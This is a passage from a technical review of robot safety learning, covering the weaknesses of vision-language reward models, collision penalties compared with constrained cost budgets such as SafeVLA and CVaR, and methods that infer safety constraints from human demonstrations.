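None of the interfaces in the study could report that the evidence was insufficient. The specialised models return a score for every input, and the prompt for the general models told them to choose between "closer" and "further" even when the images were ambiguous. The finding therefore reflects how people have built and queried these systems. A general model might well respond that the object isn't visible if the prompt allowed that answer, but Liang and colleagues didn't test this. They treat abstention, meaning an explicit "cannot judge" separate from a low score, as an open research problem. The closest existing interface they found,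 in a model called ProgressLM, can return "unanswerable" when the video doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem from a badly placed camera.

If a pot blocks a robot camera's view of a person's hand, the right response may be to slow down, move the camera or ask. A progress score of 0.7 doesn't indicate that the robot should do any of these.

Some models perform better with more cameras. When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments in clips from three synchronised cameras, its F1 for setbacks rose from 0.348 with one view to 0.514 with all three. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine also improved, although their answers changed with the choice of main camera. Part of the weakness in the earlier table therefore comes from what a single camera misses, and adding cameras can reduce it without changing the model.

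### Ranking whole runs

The same evaluators are much better at picking the best of several finished runs. Liang and colleagues chose the run with the highest final score on each of 28 tasks where the runs ended in different states. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this was the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Final scores also work as a filter for training data. Of the top tenth of runs ranked by Robometer's scores, all were fully complete. The figure was 93% for RoboReward's scores and would be 47% for a random selection. RoboReward works well as a filter even though it has the lowest F1 for setbacks among the specialised models, because its five coarse grades are enough to separate good endings from bad ones.

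The choice of reward model matters a great deal. Among 34 failed runs from the constraints suite and the action-and-effect suite, Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of them as highly as a typical completed run, Robometer 9%, and VLAC-8B 72%.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the robot is. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a vision-language model to judge success from ten frames. It reached 95.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) on new episodes from the type of robot it was trained on. On episodes from other laboratories and robots, it rated a random success above a random failure with probability 0.890. The general model it started from achieved 0.900 with the same inputs, so the extra training did not help there.

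*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) found a similar pattern across 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward ranked first of 22 on its developers' benchmark but scored 0.62 on *FailBench*, behind several general models.

A reward model that identified task success perfectly would still accept unsafe runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) collects rollouts in which the robot completed its task but broke a physical safety rule along the way. In one, the contact force exceeds its limit and returns to normal within a single control step. In another, the robot displaces an object unrelated to the task, and the object stays displaced until the end. A model that checks for displaced objects might detect the second violation from the final image, but neither that image nor a video sampled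 once per second can reveal the first. A filter based only on task completion would keep both runs, and a policy trained on the filtered data would learn from them.

### Seeing a grasp that never happened

Lee and colleagues examined individual errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for reasoning about robots. They asked it to grade runs from 1 to 5 and, separately, to describe the videos. The model gave a 5 to a run in which the robot missed a drawer's handle and left the drawer closed, but a 2 to one in which the robot opened the drawer. It also gave a 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey hovering above a towel, although the robot had been told to move the monkey onto the towel.

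The descriptions help explain the grades. In the first video, the model correctly identified the box, the handle and the label on a can in the background. It then described the gripper closing round the handle and dragging the box, neither of which the video shows clearly. Its description of the successful run stopped before the drawer opened. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. This would be a serious weakness in a safety monitor, which could overlook an injury caused by a robot carrying soup because such injuries are not typical.

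These results come from an older model, which ranked 11th of 22 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark, with an average error of 0.906 grades. Google DeepMind (2026) released version 1.6, with improved spatial reasoning, in April 2026 and version 2 in July. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, version 2 finds the frame in which a critical event happens with 91.3% accuracy. This task is close to what the drawer videos required. On classifying progress, version 2 scores 57.4%, ahead of its predecessors and competing models. Google used different tests, so neither figure shows whether version 2 would still make the three errors. But the low scores for setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K come from models of late 2026, so the general problem persists in newer models.

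### A warning that comes from the scenery

A score can also fall before an accident for a reason that has little to do with the danger. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, examined a score that people had designed specifically for safety. It uses CLIP, a network that turns images and captions into vectors and measures how similar they are. CLIP is older and simpler than the vision-language models above, but many reward methods still build on it. The score compares each camera image with four captions of a safe racing car and four of a car in danger:

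$$m=s_{\text{safe}}-s_{\text{danger}}$$

Here $s_{\text{safe}}$ and $s_{\text{danger}}$ are the average similarities to the two groups of captions. A second formula turns the margin $m$ into a confidence value. Tetteh and Fleming computed these values for simulated cars but never gave them to the driving policies, so the policies couldn't adapt to them.

Over 130 collisions, the confidence value fell about 20 steps before contact, even when the researchers compared moments with the same distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when obstacles were far away but only 0.34, too small to distinguish from zero, when they were near. If the model were detecting obstacles, the fall should be largest when one is close. The two captions that mention a collision without describing the track showed no clear change.

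The caption experiments suggest instead that the score mostly measures how well the image matches a racing car on a track, the scene that all the original captions describe. When Tetteh and Fleming negated the four safe captions, the scores hardly changed. When they used captions about unrelated scenes, the effect reversed. A car about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the image matches less well.

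This kind of score would miss a hazard that appears in an otherwise normal scene, such as a person stepping in front of a robot that is operating correctly. How clearly the score warns of danger also depends on the camera view. In the racing task, only the driver's view gave a clear warning, while in another simulated task only the views from above did. Checking only that the score falls before crashes would not have revealed these limitations.

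### Examples of bad behaviour

Tian and colleagues blame the errors of today's reward models mainly on a lack of failures in the training data. To test a remedy, they added examples of bad behaviour to GVL's prompt, in three increasingly detailed forms, without retraining the model.

They first tried text, using a language model to condense the RoboArena evaluators' comments on each task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but failing to release it. This made little or no difference. Adding images from a real failed run raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, where failures tend to be obvious, but did not help with tool use. When the team also supplied a score for every step of the failed run, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one run where the robot drops a wiper, GVL sharply lowered its score at that moment only when it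 had such an example.

The text descriptions seem to have failed because GPT-5 couldn't recognise a drop from this camera, with this robot, at the moment it happened. It presumably didn't need an explanation that dropping things is bad. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had a similar problem when it described the scene correctly but got the grasp wrong.

The per-step scores require little human labour, which is promising, but calling them "labels" overstates their precision. RoboArena has only one human score per run, so Tian and colleagues asked GVL to score each pair of runs ten times and kept a result whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the scores for the worse run as the example. This selection ensures that the worse run gets a lower total, but not that its score falls at the right moment, which a monitor needs.

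The size of the improvement calls for some caution because the descriptions of failures came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks used in the test. The result therefore shows what a model can do after someone has already observed how robots fail at that task. Even a ten-point gain on an accuracy of at most 0.62 leaves the model wrong on more than a quarter of the tool-use pairs.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested a panel of models on FailBench, including five that developers had trained specifically to detect robot failures. All five did worse than the general models they had started from, and two answered "failure" almost regardless of the video. Many failure datasets contain staged or edited mistakes from a single laboratory, so the five models may have learned artifacts of those datasets. In FailBench, three quarters of the failures happened naturally and the sources vary widely.

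This suggests that many similar bad examples could make a reward model worse. It doesn't refute Tian and colleagues, who want real failures from many places and call on companies and laboratories to stop discarding them.

### Other explanations for the same errors

Tian and colleagues discuss several competing explanations for reward models' errors, including that the models lack the necessary sensor data. A camera doesn't measure force, and a hard push can look the same as a gentle one. But they argue that human evaluators judged the same runs well without touch or force data, so the lack of such data can't explain the errors in their experiments.

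That reply works for the lid and the nuts, which anyone can see, but not for invisible harm, because the study also uses the human judgements as its standard of correctness. If a robot pressed dangerously hard on a glass and both the person and the model missed it, the test would count the model as correct. *SafeVLA-Bench* includes such a case, a brief spike in contact force.

FailBench partly supports the sensing diagnosis. The models it tested did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between small parts. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped the video to the region that decides the outcome, the best model's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, but it still reached only 0.591 on the assembly tasks. Four of the 14 sources include recordings of force or sound, but no one has yet tested whether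 these would close the gap. The assembly tasks might also be difficult because the parts are small or because judging them requires specialist knowledge about the assembly board.

Another view is that reward models should report when they are uncertain. A model would then not have to recognise every kind of accident, as long as it could flag videos unlike those it was trained on. Tian and colleagues object that if a model is trained only on good behaviour, there is no way to measure how often it scores bad behaviour as good, since that rate depends on failures nobody has recorded. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to alarms whose thresholds engineers set using successful runs.

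But more failure data won't solve the problem of the wrist camera facing the drawer. The model needs a separate output for cases it can't judge. Current models also seem to handle doubt badly. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one of their strongest models, Gemma-4-31B, and found that it leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. More reasoning didn't remove this bias.

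The remaining proposal is to replace learned scores with rules that a program can check. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing such rules about quantities that change over time. A rule for the lid might require it to stay at least 2 centimetres from the bowl throughout the run. If $d(t)$ is the distance in metres, the rule's robustness is

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(d(t)-0.02\big)$$

A negative $\rho$ means that the run broke the rule at some point. Because the formula takes the minimum over the whole run, nothing the robot does afterwards can raise $\rho$. The progress scores, by contrast, kept rising after the collision. *SafeVLA-Bench* uses rules of this kind to identify the exact step at which a successful run became unsafe.

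Tian and colleagues accept these advantages but say such rules have been hard to extend to the full variety of real situations. Someone has to anticipate the bowl, choose the distance and supply a reliable measurement of $d(t)$, which in a kitchen usually comes from a camera and another learned model. Tian and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other, and mention early work that tries to state logical rules directly over the internal representations of pretrained models.

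## Safety as a penalty in the reward or as a separate budget

Even a reward model that had none of the errors described so far, and detected every collision the moment it happened, would return a single number that trades collisions off against progress on the task. Whether that number can enforce a safety constraint depends largely on whether the robot's actions have deterministic outcomes.

### A large enough penalty

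The simplest way to put a constraint into a reward is to subtract a penalty for breaking it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that this can work perfectly when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The best achievable value from a starting state $x$ is

$$V_p(x)=\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-p\,\gamma^{t_f}\Big]$$

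Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot receives the penalty $p$ at step $t_f$, when it enters the failure set. If it never does, the penalty term is zero.

The proof assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it happens within some maximum time $T_f$. Under this assumption, there is a finite threshold $p^*$ such that, for any larger penalty, every optimal controller avoids failure from every state where failure is still avoidable, and collects as much reward as any safe controller could. Raising the penalty further does not reduce this reward, because an optimal controller never incurs the penalty from those states.

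The minimum penalty grows quickly with the delay between the mistake and the damage. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses points while it drives to the far end but gains points while it falls off the edge. With their plotted settings, the penalty must be above 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, and above about 295 if it lasts five. Discounting shrinks the penalty during the fall, so they advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. This requires knowing part of the unsafe set as well as the failure set.

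The size of the penalty needed also depends on the rest of the reward. Another example is a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a point for being in the right orbit and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If it instead earns a point whenever it is near the right altitude, at any speed, it earns points even when it is moving too fast to be saved, and the required penalty rises to 111. A different reward, which subtracts points for high speed and thruster use, requires a penalty of 136. Progress scores resemble the altitude reward, since they go up as the pot nears the table even if the arm can no longer stop without spilling.

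The theorem applies to an exactly optimal controller. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network approximates the values, because the values of safe and unsafe states are then no longer independent. It is an open question whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case. A very large penalty can also lead to poor exploration or make the training problem numerically unstable. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to noisy dynamics if there are states from which the robot can avoid failure despite the noise. If there are none, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at the original task, and they suggest limiting the risk instead.

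### When a collision is only possible

Suppose a planner compares two routes for the pot. The careful route scores 0.90. The shortcut scores 0.95, but with probability $q$ the pot hits the person, and a collision scores 0. A planner that maximises the expected score takes the shortcut whenever

$$0.95\,(1-q)>0.90,\qquad\text{that is, whenever } q<0.053$$

The collision already has the lowest possible score, yet the planner accepts up to one collision in 19 runs.

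If a collision scores $-P$ instead of 0, the planner rejects the shortcut only when

$$P>\frac{0.05}{q}-0.95$$

To rule out the shortcut, the penalty must exceed about 49 when $q=0.001$ and about 499 when $q=0.0001$. Unlike in the deterministic case, no single finite penalty is large enough for every $q$ above zero.

A penalty of 49 does not fit on a scale from 0 to 1 if the two routes keep their scores. Compressing the scale so that the collision scores 0, the careful route 0.999 and the shortcut 1 would produce the same choices, but the model would then have to score the routes to within a thousandth. The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward is off by about a fifth of its scale on average.

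These figures also assume that the model detects every collision. If it detects one in four, at random, and scores the others as successes, the penalty needed at $q=0.001$ rises from 49 to 199. If the model never detects a certain kind of collision, no penalty will prevent that kind.

*ROSARL* (2023) defines the smallest penalty that produces safe policies in environments where outcomes are partly random. It relates this penalty to controllability, a measure of how much the robot's actions affect what happens next. The definition applies only where controllability is above zero. If the person is equally likely to walk into the pot whatever the robot does, a larger penalty can't teach the robot to prevent it.

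### The collision rates that driving rewards accept

The 5.3% in the pot example is an indifference point, the level of risk at which a reward makes the risky option exactly as good as the safe one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated indifference points for rewards that researchers had written by hand to train self-driving cars. They considered a car that stays parked, a car that reaches its destination and a car that crashes halfway. If $G$ is the return in each case, driving is exactly as good as staying parked when the probability $p$ of arriving satisfies

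$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrives}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crashes}}$$

The corresponding distance per collision is $\big(\tfrac{p}{1-p}+0.5\big)$ times the length of the trip. For a 10 km trip with a return of 10 for arriving, −90 for crashing and 0 for staying parked, $p$ is 0.9, and driving has a higher expected return than staying parked as long as the car covers more than 95 km per collision. To require a million kilometres per collision, the designer would have to set the return for a crash to about minus one million.

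Nine of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues examined in detail allowed this calculation. Seven of them gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked, so even a certain crash was better than not driving. The other two accepted far too many crashes. None of the nine demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest accepted about 2,000 times as many collisions as that driver has. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.)

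One argument for lenient penalties is that a car just learning to drive crashes often, and if the penalty for each crash is too large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final policy reflects the right trade-off. They found little sign of such care in the literature. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. That can reveal a car that refuses to move, but it does not test whether the reward penalizes crashes by a sensible amount.

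Some of the rewards also encouraged habits that usually go with good driving. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Thirteen of the 19 reviewed publications clearly used rewards of this sort.

The same tests work on learned rewards. RoboReward's rubric can give a 4 to a robot that breaks a bowl while delivering the pot, but it gives only a 1 to a robot that leaves the pot on the stove. In this case, the rubric has the same fault as the seven driving rewards, because the robot that causes damage scores higher than the one that doesn't finish the task.

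### A budget instead of a price

Rather than setting a price for each collision, a designer can state how many are acceptable. The constrained Markov decision process, mentioned earlier, does this by keeping the cost $c_t$ separate from the reward $r_t$ and giving its average total per run a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\qquad J_R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]$$

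The usual way to train a policy under such a budget is to turn the problem into its Lagrangian:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost and adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ if the policy's measured average cost is over budget and lowers it if the cost is under budget. So $\lambda$ is a penalty like $P$, except that the training procedure adjusts it and the designer chooses only the budget.

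In the pot example, suppose each collision counts as 1 and the shortcut has a collision probability of 0.001. The two routes are then equally good at $\lambda\approx49$, as before. If the budget is 0.0005 collisions per run, the best policy takes the shortcut in half of its runs. But a fixed penalty cannot single out that policy, because the best policy always takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below the threshold and never takes it when $\lambda$ is above, while at the threshold every mixture of the two routes scores the same.

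Massiani and colleagues use a similar example to show the limits of their positive result. Their system can stay safe and earn nothing, or fail and earn a point, and the risk budget allows it to fail 10% of the time. Only one penalty makes failing 10% of the time optimal, and at that penalty always failing is optimal too. They conclude that penalties suit a constraint that allows no risk but are poorly suited to one that allows a little.

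### Preferences that no single reward reproduces

A budget can also reverse the order of two plans when both are combined with the same third option. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives an abstract example with sequences of two actions, and the same reversal can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the budget is a 1% chance of a collision. Plan A scores 0.90 with a 0.5% chance, and plan B scores 0.95 with a 1.5% chance. Only A is within the budget, so the designer prefers A.

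Now a coin toss decides whether the robot carries out the plan or waits. Waiting scores 0.20 and never causes a collision. With plan A, the average score is 0.55 and the chance of a collision is 0.25%. With plan B, they are 0.575 and 0.75%. Both options are now within the budget, so the designer prefers B for its higher score. Ranking by expected reward cannot produce this reversal, because the coin toss halves each plan's expected reward and adds the same amount to both, which keeps their order the same.

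Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a combination of several objectives only if that combination amounts to a weighted sum. A single reward therefore cannot reproduce the ranking given by maximising one objective on condition that another reaches a threshold, except in degenerate cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

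This is compatible with Massiani and colleagues' theorem because they require only that the optimal controller be safe and do the task as well as safety allows. Skalse and Abate also want the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training on a realistic robotics problem rarely finds the optimum. They accept that if only the optimum mattered, a suitable reward would exist for any fixed, deterministic policy. Their standard is more relevant for robots trained with neural networks, because a guarantee about the best possible policy implies little about the one that training produces.

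Their theorem on risk aversion concerns a single objective. Someone might prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe such a preference with a function that flattens as the total rises, such as a square root: $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ is more than $\tfrac12\sqrt{11}\approx1.66$. Skalse and Abate ask whether a new reward could have this flattened total as its return. They prove that if two rewards put all conceivable courses of events in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns must satisfy

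$$G_1=a+b\,G_2,\qquad b>0$$

This allows rescaling the points or adding a constant to them, but not making each additional point count for less. A risk-averse choice can depend on how many points the robot has already collected, while a Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action.

The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including physically impossible ones. Other transformations are possible in an environment where each final state reveals everything that led to it. A reward model that takes the whole video as input is not Markovian in the camera image, so it could take earlier events into account. Bowling and colleagues find that adding the history to the state resolves their example of a risk-sensitive goal. Adding the history does not help with the average budget, because the coin toss causes the same reversal even if the reward depends on the complete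 history.

Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what a robot *could* do, such as always being able to return to its starting point. For any one environment, some reward expresses such an instruction, but in general no single reward does so in every environment. Staying out of the unsafe set is an instruction of this kind. For example, a penalty for driving at 30 km/h ten metres from a wall is right on ice, where the robot can't stop in time, but wrong on a dry road, where it can.

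One can reply that preferences like these are irrational, so being unable to express them is not a flaw in rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over uncertain outcomes amount to maximising an expected number exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The budget in the coin example violates the independence axiom, under which mixing both options with the same third option must not change which is better. An absolute ban on scalding violates the continuity axiom, which requires a break-even point between a gamble and a sure thing, because the ban makes no chance of a scald, however small, worth getting the soup to the table. Bowling and colleagues show that a single Markovian reward can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies these four axioms and a fifth about how preferences carry over time.

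The reply is partly convincing. In the coin example, plan B becomes acceptable because the robot spends half its runs waiting, which makes the person no safer when the robot does move. Nor can anyone apply an absolute ban consistently, since carrying hot soup always involves some risk. A consistent designer could therefore include a penalty for collisions in the reward. But the axioms guarantee only that a suitable penalty exists, and Knox and colleagues' results show how far off the penalty can be when researchers choose it with other things in mind. A budget is easier to state and check, even if it does not express a perfectly rational preference.

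### SafeVLA

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied constrained training to a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into actions. They took a model trained by imitation and trained it further in simulation, where a household robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both.

The researchers wrote the rules for assigning costs by hand, and the simulator detected violations. The robot incurred a cost of 1 for colliding while stuck in a tight corner, hitting an obstacle it had seen earlier but could no longer see, damaging fragile things near its target, making a precariously placed object fall, or touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. SafeVLA therefore tests training under a budget, not whether a learned model can recognise violations. The simulator tracks the position of every object, but a robot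 in a real kitchen would need another source for the costs.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with FLaRe, which trains on task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety costs from the reward. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the average cost per run.

| Task | Task reward only | Costs subtracted from reward | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 0.822; 12.36 | 0.750; 4.76 | 0.865; 1.85 |
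| Pick up an object | 0.912; 7.08 | 0.918; 7.50 | 0.928; 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 0.605; 43.36 | 0.450; 18.19 | 0.637; 8.08 |

Summed over the three tasks, the cost was 83.58% lower than with FLaRe, and success rates were slightly higher. Subtracting the costs from the reward worked much less well and did not reduce the cost of picking things up at all. Zhang and colleagues also tried fixed penalties from 0.01 to 10 on the search task. None that met the cost limit had as high a success rate as the adjustable multiplier. The multiplier is also a penalty at every moment of training, so its advantage probably comes from changing as the policy improves. Knox and colleagues recommended a similar approach for collision penalties.

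The policy also kept its cost comparatively low on tasks designed to be impossible, averaging 2.20 compared with 71.68 for FLaRe. However, a budget constrains only what the policy encounters during training, so the training scenes mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost on the search task was 5.01 instead of 1.85, and its success rate dropped to 0.645.

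The limit for the search task was 2.32, a fifth of the cost that FLaRe had settled at. Each violation has a cost of 1, so this limit allows an average of more than two violations per run. SafeVLA met the limit under normal test conditions but exceeded it in all four tests with altered colours, lighting or materials, where the average cost ranged from 2.49 to 3.21. With a looser limit of 5.80, the average cost was 5.91 even without such changes. The Lagrangian pushes the policy towards its budget but does not guarantee that the policy stays within it.

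In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested SafeVLA and counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violations. On the search task, they measured an average cost of 1.82, nearly the same as Zhang and colleagues found, but a success rate of 0.59 instead of 0.865. This suggests that in about a quarter of all runs, the robot found the object but committed at least one violation.

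Tayal and Nambi's method uses a learned estimate of whether the robot can still avoid a violation. Where it can, according to the estimate, training uses only the task reward. Elsewhere, training uses only the safety estimate, so the two are never added together. On a simulated wheeled robot, this gave a success rate of 0.54 and an average cost of 6.90, compared with 0.33 and 7.80 when they used the same estimate as a Lagrangian penalty. In this test, keeping safety separate from the reward mostly improved success, and the cost remained considerable either way.

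Constrained training also has to produce violations to learn from, which is one reason to do it in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes avoiding risky exploration with a real robot by training on imagined runs inside a world model, a learned program that predicts what the robot would see after each action.

### What a bounded average leaves open

Two policies with the same average cost can have very different worst runs, as described earlier. To expose the difference, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, called the conditional value at risk:

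$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)}$$

Here $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(100)}$ are the costs of 100 test runs in ascending order. If 90 runs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the worst tenth of runs average 100.

Five standard algorithms for constrained training produced policies that far exceeded the cost budget of 25 in their worst runs on three simulated navigation tasks. The average cost of the worst tenth of runs was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also failed by the usual measure, because their average cost over all runs exceeded the budget. The exception was the policy trained with an algorithm called CPO on the easiest task. Its average cost of 19 was within the budget, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139, and it achieved only about a ninth of the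 return of the best policies.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods on that task, including some that penalise the worst runs directly and one that gives the policy its remaining budget as an input. None of the 17 configurations they plotted brought the worst tenth of runs within budget, and the stricter ones lost nearly all of their return. The methods did better on simulated walking and running robots. On the two tasks where the worst runs had been least safe, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian with a lower budget during training, brought those runs within budget without a collapse in return. The researchers think this works when a policy can often produce runs that are both safe and successful. In the navigation tasks, the safe runs were either rare or achieved little.

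In the distribution that Zhang and colleagues plot, SafeVLA's worst run has a safety cost of 10, compared with 358 for FLaRe's. The training objective limits only the average cost, so it doesn't guarantee a similar improvement in the worst runs on another task.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment of a run instead of the total cost. A single severe collision then counts in full, even if the rest of the run is safe. But the limit applies to the expected peak, which is still an average over runs.

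Proofs about constrained training often use the phrase "with high probability", which is easy to misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the learning process, every policy its method selects during training has an *expected* cost within the budget. An individual run of such a policy may still exceed the budget.

The probability limits of Mestres and colleagues avoid part of this problem because a run counts as 1 if it ever leaves the safe set and 0 otherwise. But their bound requires a lot of data because the number of rollouts grows with the number of policy parameters. For a network with a million parameters, gradient estimates of at most 1 per parameter, an error tolerance of 0.1 and a 0.1% chance of error per update, their formula would require more than four billion rollouts per update.

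A limit on the probability of a violation still does not guarantee that the robot's next action is safe, because that action could be the one in a thousand that the budget allows to be a violation. The multiplier and the budget are also used only during training, so neither checks what the network does once the robot is working. *VLSA* (2025) criticizes SafeVLA for having no explicit mechanism to enforce limits while the robot acts. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes such a mechanism. It converts the remaining budget and the remaining time into a limit $\tau_t$ for the next action, and the robot may carry out an action only if $c(s_t,a_t)\le\tau_t$. To apply this rule in a kitchen, the robot would have to know the cost of swinging the pot past someone's face before doing so.

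## Learning constraints from safe demonstrations and human feedback

SafeVLA's training depended on rules written by researchers and on a simulator that could detect every violation. Most of the rules that keep a kitchen safe are unwritten, but the people who cook there follow them every day. A robot might infer these rules from their behaviour. Alternatively, the robot could generate hypothetical examples of dangerous behaviour for people to judge, without carrying them out.

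### What a detour reveals

Suppose a cook who wants to be quick takes six seconds to carry a pot to the table, walking round a colleague, when the straight line would take four. Something about the straight line must be off limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) build a method on this inference in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. They assume that the learner knows how the system moves and what the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as time. Any path the system could follow that does better by this measure must then break the unknown constraint, since the demonstrator would otherwise have taken it.

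Cooks leave most actions undemonstrated, and only some of those are forbidden. Carrying the pot twice round the table is pointless, but it takes longer than the demonstrated route, so the method draws no conclusion from its absence. However, the method wrongly classes a quicker, harmless route as forbidden if the cook never thought of it. Chou and colleagues allow for this by assuming a limit on how far the demonstrations fall short of the optimum. If the demonstrated route takes six seconds and the cook may be up to 20% slower than the best permitted route, only routes that take less than five seconds count as evidence of a constraint.

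Knowing that a path is unsafe does not show where on the path the danger lies. The method therefore divides the space into cells and looks for maps $O$, with $O(z)=1$ for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{demonstrated path}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}}O(z)\ge 1$$

for every demonstrated path and every cheaper one. Usually many maps fit. To test a particular cell, the program marks it safe and checks whether any map still fits. If none does, the cell is certainly unsafe. In one example with 25 cells, there are about 34 million possible maps. Four safe demonstrations cut the number to 256, and adding the cheaper paths cut it to 3. No further demonstration could decide between those three, because no cheaper path passes through just one of the two cells in doubt.

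Demonstrations can prove that a state is unsafe only if it lies near the edge of the forbidden region. The proof requires a path that does better than the demonstration by the demonstrator's own objective, and on which every other state is known to be safe. Such a path can go only one time step deep into the forbidden region before leaving it. If the demonstrator minimises distance, a straight demonstration reveals no unsafe states, because no shorter path exists. For example, a cook who walks straight past a hot stove provides no evidence that the stove is dangerous.

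A robot can infer more from demonstrations if it knows the form of the constraint. Suppose the rule is to keep the pot at least some unknown distance from people. A cook passes at 40 cm, although passing at 30 cm would have saved more time than the cook's imprecision can explain. The limit is then more than 30 cm and at most 40 cm. Every limit in that range allows 45 cm and forbids 25 cm, but some allow 35 cm and others forbid it. The same three researchers use this idea in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), where a state is guaranteed safe if every constraint that fits the demonstrations allows it, and guaranteed unsafe if every such constraint forbids it. In *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020), they explain how a planner can use these regions. A path that stays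 within the guaranteed-safe region is guaranteed safe. If the planner cannot find one, it can still avoid the guaranteed-unsafe region, but the resulting path may be unsafe.

These guarantees fail if the assumed form of the constraint is wrong. For example, a single minimum distance cannot express a rule that lets a robot carry cold soup closer to people than boiling soup. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) gives a similar example, in which spilling a jar of liquid is a serious threat in an older adult's home but perhaps less so in a factory.

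### A game between two players

Researchers call this kind of inference inverse constraint learning. Grids become impractical when the state has many dimensions, so newer methods use neural networks. Qadri and colleagues work with a version that Kim and colleagues devised in 2023, which treats the problem as a game. In round $n$, one player looks for the policy that earns the most reward on each task $k$ while obeying the current constraint $\hat c_n$:

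$$\pi_k^{(n)}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,r_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,\hat c_n)\le d$$

The other player looks for the constraint that penalises these policies as heavily as possible compared with the expert's policies $\pi_k^E$, averaged over the $K$ tasks and all rounds so far:

$$\hat c_{n+1}=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi_k^{(i)},c)-J(\pi_k^{E},c)\Big]$$

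$J(\pi,f)$ is the expected total of $f$ over a run of policy $\pi$, and $d$ is a limit on the cost.

The first round has no constraints, so the policy carries the pot straight through where the colleague is standing. The cook never did that, so the second player forbids it. In the next round the policy may pass within a centimetre of the colleague, and the second player forbids that too. In practice, the second player is a classifier that learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the expert's.

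The classifier cannot directly distinguish places the cook avoided because they were dangerous from places the cook had no task to do in. Demonstrating several tasks reduces this problem. If the cook also carries pots to the sink, those runs show that the area around the sink is allowed.

### Why the game recovers the unsafe set

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the learned constraint marks the whole unsafe set, not only the failure set.

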